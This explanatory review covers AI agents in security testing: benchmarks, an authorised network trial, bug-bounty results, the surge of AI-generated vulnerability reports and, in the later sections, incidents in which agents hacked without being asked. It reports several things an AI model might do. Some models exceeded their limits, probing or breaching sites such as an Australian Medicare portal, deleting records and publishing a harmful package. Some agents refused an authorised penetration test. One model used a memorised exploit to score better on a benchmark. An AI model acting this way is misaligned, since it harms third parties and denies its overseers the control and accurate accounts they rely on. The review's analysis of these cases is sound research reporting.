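In *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs*, Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues (2026) picked 30 of these challenges, covering 14 kinds of flaw, and solved them all by hand to see where agents went wrong. An agent running on the older GPT-4.1 solved 9. With GPT-5 it solved 19, and adding a planner and an evaluator that criticised each step did not raise that number. Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, also solved 19, using Claude Opus 4.5. The agents tended to fail the same tasks, including those involving business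 logic, blind SQL injection and race conditions (flaws that depend on the exact timing of requests).

*What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much better result with the same Claude model. Its agent, a successor to PentestGPT, solved up to 91% of all 104 challenges, while Claude Code solved 63% of the 30 in Bouchari's test. Much of the difference could come from the choice of challenges. Deng's agent left about nine unsolved. If all nine were among Bouchari's 30, it would have solved 21 of them, only two more than Claude Code. But it's unlikely that all nine were in that set, so the better agent probably explains some of the difference too.

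Deng and colleagues also read 200 records of failed runs by five earlier systems. In 42% of them, the agent chose the right approach but lacked a tool or wrote the command incorrectly. In the other 58%, it had what it needed but planned badly, by losing track of a password it had found earlier, committing too soon to a poor route, or exploring without ever acting. Tool problems dominated in the XBOW challenges, which typically take one to three steps, while planning problems dominated in a simulated company network that required five to ten.

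The authors argue that agents plan badly because they cannot judge how difficult a route will be, and that better models alone will not solve this. Giving the agent a way to judge difficulty cut its rate of planning failures from 58% to 27%. The claim about better models now looks weaker. According to OpenAI's July card, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found that GPT-5.6 Sol completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. The test used a network, not a web application, but it suggests that newer models plan better over long tasks.

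### The business-logic benchmark

A business-logic flaw breaks a rule specific to one application, such as who may read an unpublished release. In *Discovery or Memorization?*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called AnonVul from 132 real flaws of this kind, made public between January 2025 and March 2026. One was in a log-management program, where a user with read-only rights could create an access token in an administrator's name. The request looks ordinary and the server answers it as it would a permitted one, but it is a violation because the token belongs to somebody else.

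Because such flaws are difficult to grade, the researchers prepared a vulnerable copy of each application, a repaired copy and a hidden monitor to detect the forbidden effect. They accepted the monitor only if it was triggered by a known exploit on the vulnerable copy but not on the repaired one. They also removed product names, version numbers and other identifying details. Each agent then had one attempt at each flaw in a black-box test and another with read-only access to the source code. Each attempt was limited to 20 minutes and $5.

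| Model | Running application only | With source code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19.70% | 26.52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.91% | 21.21% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.36% | 25.00% |
| GLM 5.2 | 13.64% | 21.21% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 4.55% | 6.82% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 1.52% | 7.58% |

In the black-box setting, the best model found 26 of the 132 flaws. Every model scored higher with the source code, and GPT-5.4's score more than doubled. Together, the six models found only 63 of the flaws across both settings.

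In 35% of the failed runs, the agent never worked out which rule the application was breaking. In Gitea, a code-hosting program, for example, a collaborator with read-only rights could obtain an unpublished release. Opus 4.8 recognised the problem from the running application alone. GPT-5.4 reported four real defects in the same program, but did not realise that the release was unpublished or that the collaborator should not have it.

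Another 24% of the failures came from badly run experiments. GLM 5.2 spent more than a hundred actions requesting orders from an online shop with order numbers it had made up, and never obtained a real order to test with. In a related experiment, it tried to test whether one user could delete another's login key, but it first deleted the key from the owner's account, so there was no key left for the test.

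The newest models are largely missing from these results. Yang and colleagues chose ten flaws that all six models had missed and retested them with limits of 60 minutes and $50, adding GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Sol succeeded in 4 of its 20 attempts, the best result of any model. OpenAI's safeguards blocked all 20 of Astra's attempts, so the benchmark does not show what Astra can do.

### Injection and business logic compared

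GPT-5.3-Codex solved 90% of the CVE-Bench tasks it tried, while the later GPT-5.4 found 11% of the business-logic flaws in AnonVul under similar black-box conditions. This is the closest thing to a comparison within one family of models. CVE-Bench includes flaws other than injection, and AnonVul hides product names and sets a tight budget, but these differences probably don't explain a gap of nearly 80 points.

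An agent can learn the signs of SQL injection once and use them on any application. A business-logic flaw, like the clerk's access to the payroll report, often gives no such sign, so the agent has to infer the application's rules and then set up the users and records needed to test them.

The division is not absolute. The agents in Bouchari's study failed at blind SQL injection, but the test set contained only one such challenge. Fan and colleagues describe a blind SQL injection puzzle that only 4.1% of 1,096 human teams had solved. Their agent failed at first, then solved it after revising its own instructions between attempts. CodeWall's account of 15 blind iterations against Lilli is therefore consistent with what agents have done in laboratories.

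Some business-logic flaws are also harder to find than others. On AnonVul, models found authorisation flaws 9 percentage points more often than the rest, and flaws in multi-step workflows 12 points less often. Broken object-level authorisation is probably among the easier flaws to find, because the rule it breaks is usually simple.

### Memorised answers

All 40 flaws in CVE-Bench became public in 2024, so the training data of later models may include descriptions of them and of how to exploit them. OpenAI found a model relying on memory in ExploitBench, a test built on 41 published flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, but in one task it could not exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different published flaw from memory. OpenAI acknowledged that memory may have inflated the score.

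OpenAI then assembled 20 flaws that had become public after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than its predecessor, and it also found and exploited two flaws that nobody had reported. Memory of published flaws had made the older test easier, but Astra could evidently find and exploit flaws it had never read about.

Yang and colleagues measured the effect directly by restoring the product names and versions for 20 of the flaws they had tested and running the six models again. The success rate rose from 21% to 41%. For Copyparty, a file-sharing program, it rose from 2 of 12 runs to all 12. But in 17 of the 240 runs, a model that had succeeded without the name failed with it. Kimi K2.6, for example, recognised Gitea and spent its time on old Gitea flaws unrelated to the one being tested.

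The higher figure is more realistic for well-known open-source products, because testers and attackers will usually know the product's name. For an in-house system such as Lilli, the results without names are a better guide, since a model is unlikely to have read anything about its code or past flaws.

### Repeated attempts, cost and false positives

An agent's score depends heavily on how many attempts it gets. Bouchari and colleagues counted a challenge as solved if the agent succeeded at least once in three runs. By that measure, each of their GPT-5 designs solved 19 of the 30 challenges. But the simplest design succeeded in 45 of its 90 individual runs, while the one with a planner and an evaluator succeeded in 53.

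More attempts do not always help much, however. In Fan's tests without descriptions, the best of the four models solved 18.3% of the CVE-Bench tasks on one attempt and 20% within sixteen. If each attempt had independently had an 18.3% chance of solving any given task, sixteen attempts would have solved about 96% of the tasks (1 − 0.817¹⁶ ≈ 0.96). Instead, the agent kept solving the same few tasks and hardly ever solved the others. When Fan and colleagues let it revise its instructions after each failure, it solved 37.5% within sixteen runs. Repeated attempts can also expose an intruder, which is one reason OpenAI measured success per attempt on CVE-Bench.

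These tests also record failed runs, so the cost per success can be calculated. Bouchari's best design cost $0.59 per run on average, or about $1.00 per success. AnonVul had a limit of $5 per run, so its 132 black-box runs with Opus 4.8 could cost at most $660, or about $25 for each of the 26 flaws found. CodeWall's $20 for Lilli looks plausible beside these figures. But every laboratory target contains a flaw, while testers of live systems also pay to search applications that have none.

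False positives take time to check. Yang and colleagues let agents submit an exploit when they believed they had found one. Opus 4.8 submitted in about half of its runs, and 48% of those submissions produced the effect that the monitor was set up to detect. MiniMax M2.5 submitted nearly as often, but only 10% of its submissions were correct. In one run it treated a "401 Unauthorized" page as proof that it had got in. Kimi K2.6 submitted in only 6% of its runs, and 88% of those submissions were correct. The benchmark credits only the one flaw it was built around, so some rejected submissions may describe real flaws, like GPT-5.4's four defects in Gitea. The false-alarm rates implied by these percentages are therefore probably too high.

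### From a test score to an unknown application

An agent's score on planted or known flaws is its chance of success when a suitable flaw is present. Its chance of finding a flaw in a randomly chosen application that nobody has examined is that score multiplied by the share of such applications that contain a suitable flaw. If an agent scores 90% and one application in twenty contains such a flaw, that chance is 4.5%.

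False alarms make an even bigger difference. If the agent also reports a flaw in a share *f* of the applications that have none, the proportion of its reports that are right is

*bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

If *f* is 10%, 90% of the reports are right when half of all applications have a flaw, but only 32% are right for the same agent when one in twenty does. In a test where every application is flawed, *b* equals 1 and *f* drops out of the formula, so the test cannot measure it. Yang and colleagues have a repaired copy of each of their 132 applications, but they used these only to check their monitors. Running the agents on the repaired copies would be a good way to estimate *f*.

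Test scores can also be too low. Real applications often have several flaws, and an intruder needs only one, but AnonVul counts a run as a failure unless the agent finds a particular flaw. Scores can be too high as well, because the sandboxes generally have no security staff who might notice and block the agent. Deng and colleagues therefore treat their scores as measures of specific technical skills, not as predictions of real-world success.

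The security company Irregular built a test called FrontierCyber to avoid some of these problems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* explains that many existing tests rely on documented flaws, artificial targets or known solutions. FrontierCyber gives a model a goal and current software and hardware with their normal defences and no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Neither solved any in the hardest category, and Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

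These results are good evidence that a current model can find unknown flaws in real products. They do not show how likely it is to find one in an ordinary company's web application, because Irregular chose the targets and they include databases, browsers and phones. Trials on an organisation's own live systems, such as one in which an agent called ARTEMIS worked alongside professional testers, provide more direct evidence of that.

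## Authorised testing and bug reports: agents beside human testers

In the ARTEMIS trial, ten professional testers and several agents searched for flaws in the live computer science network of a large research university. The network had about 8,000 machines in 12 subnetworks, and nobody had planted flaws in it. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, describe the trial as the first comprehensive comparison of agents and professionals on a working organisation's systems.

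### How the ARTEMIS trial worked

The researchers paid each professional $2,000 and asked for at least ten hours of work. They also ran six existing agents and two versions of their own agent, ARTEMIS. In ARTEMIS, a supervising model keeps a task list and assigns tasks to sub-agents, up to eight of which worked at once. A separate module tries to reproduce each suspected flaw before ARTEMIS reports it. One version ran entirely on GPT-5, and the other on a mix of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Both ran for 16 hours, but the researchers counted only the first ten hours.

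A researcher watched every agent throughout and could stop it at any time, while the university's IT staff monitored the network. No agent went outside the scope.

Each valid finding earned points for detection difficulty (*D*, from 1 to 10), exploitation difficulty (*E*, from 1 to 10) and severity (*S*, from 1 for a minor observation to 8 for a critical flaw):

- exploited: *D* + *E* + *S*
- only confirmed: *D* − 0.2*E* + *S*

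For example, several testers found servers that still accepted the manufacturer's default password. This was a critical flaw with a difficulty of 3 on both scales, so a tester received 14 points for logging in and 10.4 for only confirming that the conditions for the flaw were present. The formula therefore penalises stopping at confirmation, which is often the prudent choice on a live system, but deducts nothing for false reports.

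| Rank | Tester | Reports | Valid | Severity points | Difficulty points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Professional 1 | 13 | 100% | 44 | 67.4 | 111.4 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS, mixed models | 11 | 82% | 54 | 41.2 | 95.2 |
| 3 | Professional 2 | 8 | 100% | 45 | 45.0 | 90.0 |
| 4 | Professional 4 | 13 | 100% | 64 | 21.8 | 85.8 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 29 | 24.2 | 53.2 |
| 11 | Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 26 | 12.6 | 38.6 |
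| 14 | CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 57% | 13 | 10.6 | 23.6 |
| 15 | CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 12 | 7.4 | 19.4 |

The better version of ARTEMIS outscored nine of the ten professionals. That result does not depend much on the scoring formula, since the agent also ranked second on severity alone and third on either difficulty or the number of valid findings. But the margin was small, and either Professional 2 or Professional 4 would have passed it by finding one more default password.

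The other agents did much worse. Claude Code and an agent called MAPTA refused the task, and a third, Incalmo, stalled early, so none of the three found anything. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, stopped after less than 20 minutes. GPT-5 scored 53.2 points inside ARTEMIS but 19.4 inside CyAgent, although the two combinations had done about equally well on Cybench, a set of security puzzles. The puzzles evidently didn't test whatever made ARTEMIS better on a large network, probably its ability to keep working for hours.

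### False reports, graphical interfaces and cost

Of the professionals' 71 reports, 69 were valid. ARTEMIS was less reliable, even with its checking module. In one case, it reported that it had logged in with a default password because the server had answered "200 OK", a code that normally means success. But the server had sent it back to the login page, which anyone looking at a screen would have noticed.

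ARTEMIS worked through text commands and could not operate graphical interfaces well. Eight of the ten professionals found that they could take control of a Windows machine through a remote-control page in the browser. ARTEMIS found the same page, reported two minor misconfigurations and moved on. Text commands were an advantage on one old server, whose management page modern browsers refused to load. The professionals gave up on it, but both versions of ARTEMIS got in without a browser.

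Lin and colleagues then gave the GPT-5 version hints about four flaws that it had missed. It found each at least once, which suggests that it had the technical skill but did not recognise where to look. One of the four was SQL injection in a university web application, which the agent found only with the most detailed of five levels of hint. The higher-ranked version's valid findings were mostly default passwords, open file shares and outdated services. The trial is therefore better evidence about searching a large network than about testing a single web application.

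The paper's summary compares $18 an hour for "certain ARTEMIS variants" with $60 for a professional, which is roughly an average American tester's salary divided by working hours. The $18 version came seventh, with 55% of its reports valid, while the version that came second cost $59 an hour. At these rates, ten hours of work cost about $30 per valid finding for the cheaper version, $66 for the better one and $87 for the professionals.

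These figures exclude the cost of the person who watched each agent. If that person had also cost $60 an hour, a valid finding from either version would have cost about $130. An owner could save money by letting an agent run unwatched, but Lin and colleagues did not think it safe to do so on a network people were using.

The trial also differed from ordinary work in ways that probably helped the agents. Penetration tests usually last one or two weeks, which gives people time to follow up on what they notice. The IT staff knew about the trial and approved suspicious actions that they would otherwise have blocked. According to the paper's appendix, the team designed a second version of ARTEMIS after studying how Professional 2 worked. The appendix also lists findings by an "A0", apparently an earlier version, which does not appear in the ranking. If A0 was an earlier version, the ranked agents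 may have benefited from lessons learned on the same network. Professional 1 also had an advantage, having studied the network from outside before the test began.

### What has changed since

The models in the trial are now more than a year old. When Lin and colleagues wrote, leading models solved at most about half of the tasks on CVE-Bench and similar tests, but GPT-5.3-Codex reached 90% on CVE-Bench a few months later. Lin and colleagues expected that agents able to operate a screen would have much less trouble with graphical interfaces. They left out PentestGPT because it needed a person to take part, but *Big Enough to Break Out* (2026) tests a newer version that runs by itself on Claude Opus 4.8.

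A current agent would probably rank higher in a repeat of the trial. A reduction in false reports is less certain, given how many of Claude Opus 4.8's submissions on AnonVul were rejected.

### XBOW on HackerOne

Bug bounty programmes, in which an organisation invites outsiders to look for flaws within a published scope and pays for valid reports, provide evidence from many more systems. HackerOne hosts programmes for many organisations and ranks the people who take part. Waisman (2025) reports in *XBOW on HackerOne* that XBOW's agent reached the top of HackerOne's US leaderboard in 2025 and led the global one by August.

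XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* says that the agent submitted nearly 1,060 reports, and that the programmes had reached a decision on 886 of them. They had accepted 433 (49%), had already received 208 (23%) from someone else, and had classed the other 245 (28%) as informative or not applicable. Some of the informative reports described real flaws that a programme's rules excluded, but these counts still contradict the post's claim that the programmes had confirmed every submission as a real issue.

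An acceptance rate of 49% is good evidence of skill because the organisations that received the reports decided which to accept, and they had no stake in XBOW's success. But the rate reflects human screening as well as the agent's work, since XBOW's security staff reviewed every report before submission, as HackerOne's rules for automated tools required. The company does not say how many reports its staff discarded.

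XBOW also chose its targets. It built a system that scored websites on features such as their technology, login forms and number of endpoints, and sent the agent to the most promising ones. This makes sense for bounty hunting, but it makes the record a poor guide to average applications. Like CodeWall, XBOW does not say how many searches found nothing. A leaderboard also rewards volume, and XBOW says the agent can scan thousands of applications at once.

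Automated checks screened the agent's reports before any person read them. If the agent claimed it could run a script on a page, for instance, a separate browser loaded the page to check whether the script ran. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, who leads work on the agent, prefers checks that do not rely on a model's judgement. NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne* quotes him saying he had given "lots of good reasons not to trust language models" about whether a flaw exists.

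XBOW then turned to testing customers' software before release, while human bounty hunters are still at work. In *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (Zorz, 2026), Kara Sprague, HackerOne's chief executive, says payments to researchers rose 26% in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier. She expects routine findings to earn less, and thinks people are still better at finding flaws that depend on how a business works, such as a refund process that someone can abuse. HackerOne sells access to human researchers, so it has an interest in saying this, but the low scores on AnonVul also support her view.

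### A journalist's first flaw

In November 2026, Greg Otto, a journalist at the security news site CyberScoop, described finding a security flaw in six hours with two free AI models and no coding experience. The flaw was in WPIDE, a WordPress plugin for managing files and editing code that more than 40,000 websites use. It allowed cross-site request forgery, in which an attacker tricks a logged-in administrator's browser into making a change the administrator did not intend. Otto says that an outside organisation validated his report within 24 hours and that the flaw received a CVE number (Otto, 2026, *I’ve never hunted for a software vulnerability before*).

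Otto's models were closer to the first PentestGPT than to an agent. He followed their instructions on what to install and search for, often without understanding the terms. The case is therefore weak evidence about autonomy, but it shows that someone who cannot program can now find a real flaw in widely used software.

The choice of target helped a great deal. On a model's advice, Otto avoided both abandoned software and heavily studied systems such as Linux, and settled on plugins, which account for over 90% of WordPress vulnerabilities. His technical write-up, *WPIDE ≤ 3.6.4* (2026), adds that the flaw was left over from an incomplete earlier patch. By contrast, curl, a program for transferring data, has had decades of close review. Stenberg, in *The pressure*, writes that Anthropic's Mythos model found only one problem in its first scan of curl, and that it was of low severity. (Daniel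 Stenberg founded curl and still leads its development.)

Failures probably go unreported here too, since a reporter who found nothing in six hours would have had little to write about.

Expertise still seems to make a difference. According to CyberInsider's *AI helped uncover WordPress wp2shell RCE now exploited in attacks*, the security researcher Adam Kues directed GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to look for a specific kind of serious flaw in WordPress itself, a much harder target than a plugin. The model found one in a little over ten hours for about $25. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Build WordPress Exploit Using OpenAI's GPT* estimates that the same work would take a person without AI weeks or months. Kues knew what to ask for and could judge the result. Both he and Otto had the source code, which an outsider testing a company's private application would not have.

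### Wiz's find at Snowflake

On 23 June 2026, Red Agent, an AI agent from the security company Wiz, now part of Google Cloud, found a flaw in a public code repository belonging to Snowflake, a data-storage company. Poireault (2026), in *Wiz AI Agent Finds Critical Snowflake GitHub Repo Flaw*, reports that Wiz was working under Snowflake's vulnerability disclosure programme on HackerOne, which gave outsiders permission to look for flaws.

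The repository ran an automated process whenever somebody opened an issue, GitHub's term for a public bug report or request. The process treated part of the issue's text as a command, the same basic mistake as in SQL injection, so an outsider could run commands on the machine that handled it. The flaw had been live for five days. GitHub's own security scan had examined the change that introduced it but not flagged it.

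One missed flaw shows a gap in GitHub's scan, but not that Wiz's agent misses fewer flaws overall. The scan runs on many code changes, and Wiz had no reason to write about flaws that the scan caught or that its own agent overlooked. A fair comparison would run both on the same changes and count the flaws each one missed and the false alarms each one raised.

Wiz says that the agent found and exploited the flaw, confirmed that it could reach sensitive data in Snowflake's internal issue tracker and assessed the possible damage, all without human intervention. As with CodeWall's claims about the consulting firms, only the vendor vouches for the agent's autonomy. The flaw is much easier to check than the one in Lilli, because the code and the fix are public. Snowflake fixed the flaw the same day, replaced the exposed credential the next day, and said that it found no evidence of unauthorised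 access. The agent went further than it needed to, because running a harmless command would have been enough to confirm the flaw.

### The burden of checking reports

Checking a flaw can now cost more than finding it. Help Net Security's *$20 per zero-day is already the WordPress plugin reality* describes a system that finds unknown flaws in WordPress plugins for about $20 each. A person then needs 30 to 60 minutes to verify each one, which would cost $30 to $60 at $60 an hour. The researchers called this review their main bottleneck.

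AI-assisted reports have quickly become normal. In late November 2025, bounty hunters told the WordPress security company Wordfence that they had used AI for 16% of their reports. Wordfence's *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026) put the share at about 66% by April. Some researchers may not disclose that they used AI, so the true figures could be higher.

Obviously bad reports are quick to reject. Ellis (2026) writes in *Needle problem?* that the bigger burden is plausible reports that take a skilled person an hour to disprove. Ellis, who helped build the bug bounty company Bugcrowd, explains that such companies designed their queues with the overriding aim of not dismissing a real flaw. That was workable when plausible but false reports were rare.

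Ellis cites figures from a conference talk about Microsoft's queue of bug reports. Reports rose tenfold to about 10,000 a month. The share with nothing to fix peaked at 42% and has since fallen to 24%, and an engineer needs at least an hour to rule out each one. At the current rate, that takes at least 2,400 hours a month, the full-time work of about 15 engineers. Before the increase, even a 42% rate would have taken only about 420 hours, so Microsoft now has far more false reports to check even though their share has fallen from its peak.

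The curl project began paying for security reports in 2019, and for years more than 15% of them described real vulnerabilities. In 2025 the share fell below 5%, as people sent in what curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, calls "AI slop", machine-written reports with little or no substance. Some described functions that did not exist and crashes that had never happened. Curl stopped paying at the end of January 2026, and the number of reports dropped sharply.

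From about March, however, the reports resumed even though curl no longer paid for them, and this time most were good. By the time Stenberg wrote *The pressure*, curl was receiving more than one a day, twice the rate of 2025, and had twelve confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for a single release. All the vulnerabilities confirmed in recent years were of low or medium severity. Stenberg was spending nearly all his working time on reports and worried about his own and his colleagues' health.

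QEMU, a program that imitates one kind of computer on another, had a similar jump around March. QEMU developer Bennée (2026), in *Bugpocalypse, or reporting bugs in an AI age*, attributes it to better models. The timing at two unrelated projects supports this explanation and suggests that bounties were not the main cause of the second wave.

Better reports can take longer to handle because somebody has to read them properly. Bennée describes one of nearly 4,000 words that came with its own testing program. A reader could eventually work out that it concerned a program that shut down when it received corrupted data, but an expert still had to say whether this mattered. In his October slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) estimates that each report takes hours to days of work. He considers AI great at finding bugs but still weak at judging whether a bug is a security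 problem.

Duplicate reports add to the load, since people who run similar tools on the same software find the same flaws. In a post on anchor.host, a researcher describes earning $15,600 from Wordfence for a serious flaw that Claude Opus 4.8 had found in about two hours. Wordfence learned only after paying him that another researcher had already reported the flaw, but it let him keep the money.

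### How programmes and maintainers have responded

Some large companies have restricted the bug reports they accept. GitHub split its bounty into a public and a private scheme in July 2026 (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). In August, Apple capped open reports (Ticong, 2026, *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood*). Ellis accepts such limits as a stopgap but thinks they are wrong in the long run, because a cap can also hold back a report of a real flaw, and the next person to find that flaw may not report it.

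Checking findings before sending them seems more promising. The plugin researchers required every finding to work against a running copy of the software, which removed over 80% of the false positives. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot by GitHub and Microsoft that reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, fewer than 5% of the findings reached a maintainer. With this approach, the organisation running the tool does the checking instead of volunteers.

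Bennée asks people who use AI to disclose it, trim the text, focus on parts of QEMU they use themselves, and include a fix with the report. Nearly half of QEMU's open confidential reports concern code that hardly anyone maintains, and he doubts anyone will look at those reports again.

Even confirmed flaws can wait a long time for a fix. The security firm Trail of Bits publishes a running count for an initiative covering 70 open-source projects. Of 2,036 potential bugs reported, 466 (23%) had a fix that the project had accepted, and another 213 had one awaiting a decision. According to a Linux Foundation survey covered in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026), large projects have suffered most from low-quality AI submissions, and their maintainers now rank burnout as their top concern. Some of the companies whose models generate the reports are now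 helping to pay for dealing with them. ITPro's *Big tech is clamping down on open source ‘AI slop’ reports* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft among the firms that have pledged money to two Linux Foundation security initiatives.

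## Agents that probed websites without being asked to

In 2026, several organisations reported agents that, unlike those described so far, started looking for security flaws without being told to. The agents were doing ordinary tasks, such as finding an article or a statistic.

### Truffle Security's mock company sites

*LLM Safety Tests*, a public dataset from the security company Truffle Security, describes an experiment that tested whether agents would probe websites without being asked to. It used 30 mock corporate websites, modelled on firms such as Amazon, Boeing and Goldman Sachs. The agent had a single tool, which fetched web pages, and a harmless request to find a particular article. The page that should have led to the article always returned an error message, which displayed the database query behind the page and some of the site's source code. These revealed that the site was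 open to SQL injection. The article was in the database but marked as hidden, so the agent could obtain it only by exploiting the flaw, or it could tell the user that the page was broken.

Truffle ran Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on every site 30 times each, for 1,800 runs in total. Each hidden article contained a made-up document number, and Truffle counted a run as an exploit if that number appeared in the agent's answer. This leaves little room for false positives, but it misses runs in which the agent tried to exploit the flaw and failed.

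Contra's *Protect Your Website*, a short second-hand post, says that Claude Opus exploited the flaw 70% of the time "across 1,800 runs", but only 900 of those runs used Opus. If the 70% refers to Opus alone, it exploited the flaw in 630 runs. If it refers to Opus and Sonnet together, there were 1,260 exploits, and Opus produced at least 360 of them (40% of its runs), because Sonnet had only 900 runs. The figure needs confirming, but Opus exploited the flaw often on either reading.

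The experiment's design made exploitation unusually likely. Few live sites display their own source code in an error message, and all 30 mock sites had the same kind of flaw behind the same kind of broken page. The rate is therefore weak evidence of how agents behave on a typical website. But the experiment shows that an agent can start attacking without being told to and without any hacking tools. The agents also had no obvious sign that the sites were fake. In a sample record, the agent requests the address of Amazon's real corporate site.

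TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw* describes a smaller case, in which an agent that booked gym sessions for its user cancelled another member's reservation without being asked to. The security company Aikido then built a simulated booking system and ran Claude Opus 4.6 on it ten times. The model exploited a flaw in the booking limits in nine runs. In two runs, it exploited a missing ownership check on cancellations, a case of broken object-level authorisation. It may have exploited the second flaw less often because of some restraint about other people's bookings, or because that flaw was less useful for the task, but ten runs are too few to tell.

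### Failed probes of public data sites

Agents have also done this on the live internet. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) analysed public records from a service that scans web addresses for threats. The research organisation Transluce published their report, *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, on 23 September. The records contained tens of thousands of requests that apparently came from agents, many of which were looking for data to answer research questions. On three occasions, agents that failed to get the data by ordinary means tried to exploit the site that held it.

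A week later, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu et al., 2026) added two cases, based on records from a Portuguese web archive.

| Site | Dates in 2026 | Link to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| University of New Mexico's digital library | 25–26 May | Similar activity, but no direct link |
| Data USA, a public statistics site | 28 May | Direct link to agents that OpenAI confirmed as its own |
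| Library and Archives Canada | 28 May and 9 June | Similar tactics, but no confident attribution |
| US Department of Education's civil rights data | 17 June | Thousands of requests with a tag beginning "oai" |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | 20–21 June | Direct link to agents that OpenAI confirmed as its own |

All of these attempts appear to have failed, but the records are incomplete. Cable and colleagues could not rule out that the agents attacked successfully by other routes.

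The requests did not identify who was running the agents, so the researchers compared them with the activity of a large group of agents that OpenAI had already acknowledged. Two of the attempts matched that group's targets, tactics and timing. In the wider traffic, agents also looked for many of the same data sources, and this traffic collapsed on the same day as the group's known activity. Unrelated operators would be unlikely to stop on the same day, so the timing is fairly strong evidence that the traffic came from the same group.

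The researchers could also reconstruct the agents' task in the Department of Education case. The requests matched a question in DeepSearchQA, a Google benchmark that tests how well a system finds obscure information on the web. The question asks which of four states had the most school counsellors relative to the number of students reported as victims of race-related harassment or bullying. More than 10,000 requests carried the "oai" tag, and 99.6% of those used the codes for the year, states and measure that the question required. This is good evidence that the agents had a research task rather than a hacking task, but weaker evidence about who ran them, because the benchmark is public and anyone could have added the tag.

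Attacks made up a tiny part of this traffic. The agents sent over 200,000 requests to the Department of Education's site on 17 June, and Cable and colleagues describe one rudimentary SQL injection attempt among them. That volume, an average of more than two requests a second, could also cause trouble, though the department said it had seen no impact on its services. In Canada, where the agents were looking for divorce records from 1905 to 1911, 13 of 899 requests (1.4%) were attacks. On some other US government sites, the agents broke explicit usage policies without attempting a hack.

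### What Australia and OpenAI confirmed

On the day of Transluce's first report, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that OpenAI's agents had entered several government websites. The most serious case was a June breach of a data portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Smalley and Greig (2026) report in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* that the portal contained private information, but the agents did not access anyone's medical records. Albanese said there had been no "broader compromises" to the country's network. The incidents also affected New South Wales's crime statistics bureau and Victoria's health department.

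OpenAI acknowledged the breaches and apologised for its handling of them. It had learned of the suspected breaches in mid-August but did not notify Medicare until 10 September, because it wanted to investigate first and give the government a full account. Albanese complained that the notice was late and was only an email to a generic government inbox. OpenAI agreed that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

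The Medicare breach is separate from the attempt on the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, although both involve health data. OpenAI said that the institute's case did not meet its criterion for disclosure because the activity "seemed consistent with public access", but Transluce found that agents had tried to exploit the institute's site. These accounts can both be true if the attempts failed and the agents obtained only public data. However, a disclosure rule that depends on what agents obtained will leave out failed attacks, which are just as informative about how agents behave, since an attack's success depends largely on the website's defences.

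The public records that Transluce studied showed only failed attempts, while OpenAI found the Medicare breach by reviewing its own training and evaluation activity. Outsiders will therefore probably undercount successful attacks unless developers search their own logs and publish what they find.

OpenAI has since blocked live internet access in the research environments involved and now gives agents there stored copies of web pages. It also says its current monitoring would have detected the Australian activity and alerted staff. These measures should protect websites from agents in OpenAI's research, but they do much less to protect them from agents that customers run, many of which need the live web to be useful.

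### Security tests that reached real companies

Anthropic's incidents are a separate category because the company had instructed its models to hack something. Anthropic reviews four cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026. Each prompt gave the model a fictional scenario, a target machine and a hidden piece of text to retrieve, and stated that the model had no internet access. But a misconfiguration had left the internet connected, and the models broke into real organisations' systems. Android Authority reports that Irregular, which also created FrontierCyber, built the tests, and that the models got in through basic weaknesses such as poor passwords and SQL injection.

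In the case that concerned Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on PyPI, the main public repository for Python packages, and fifteen outside systems installed it. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records. An internal research model broke into outside accounts, then stopped when it concluded that they were real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task.

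Anthropic's first report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), treated the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models repeatedly called the internet a simulation in their written reasoning. By September, Anthropic had decided that it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. It now describes the problem as recklessness combined with biased reasoning, meaning that the models interpreted evidence in whatever way justified continuing.

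Anthropic supports this with experiments in which it restarted Mythos 5 partway through the incident and edited the evidence. Clearer signs that the target was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but barely changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model that saw the same outputs without the preceding context were much more likely to recognise a real system. The model could evidently read the evidence correctly, but it usually didn't do so during the task.

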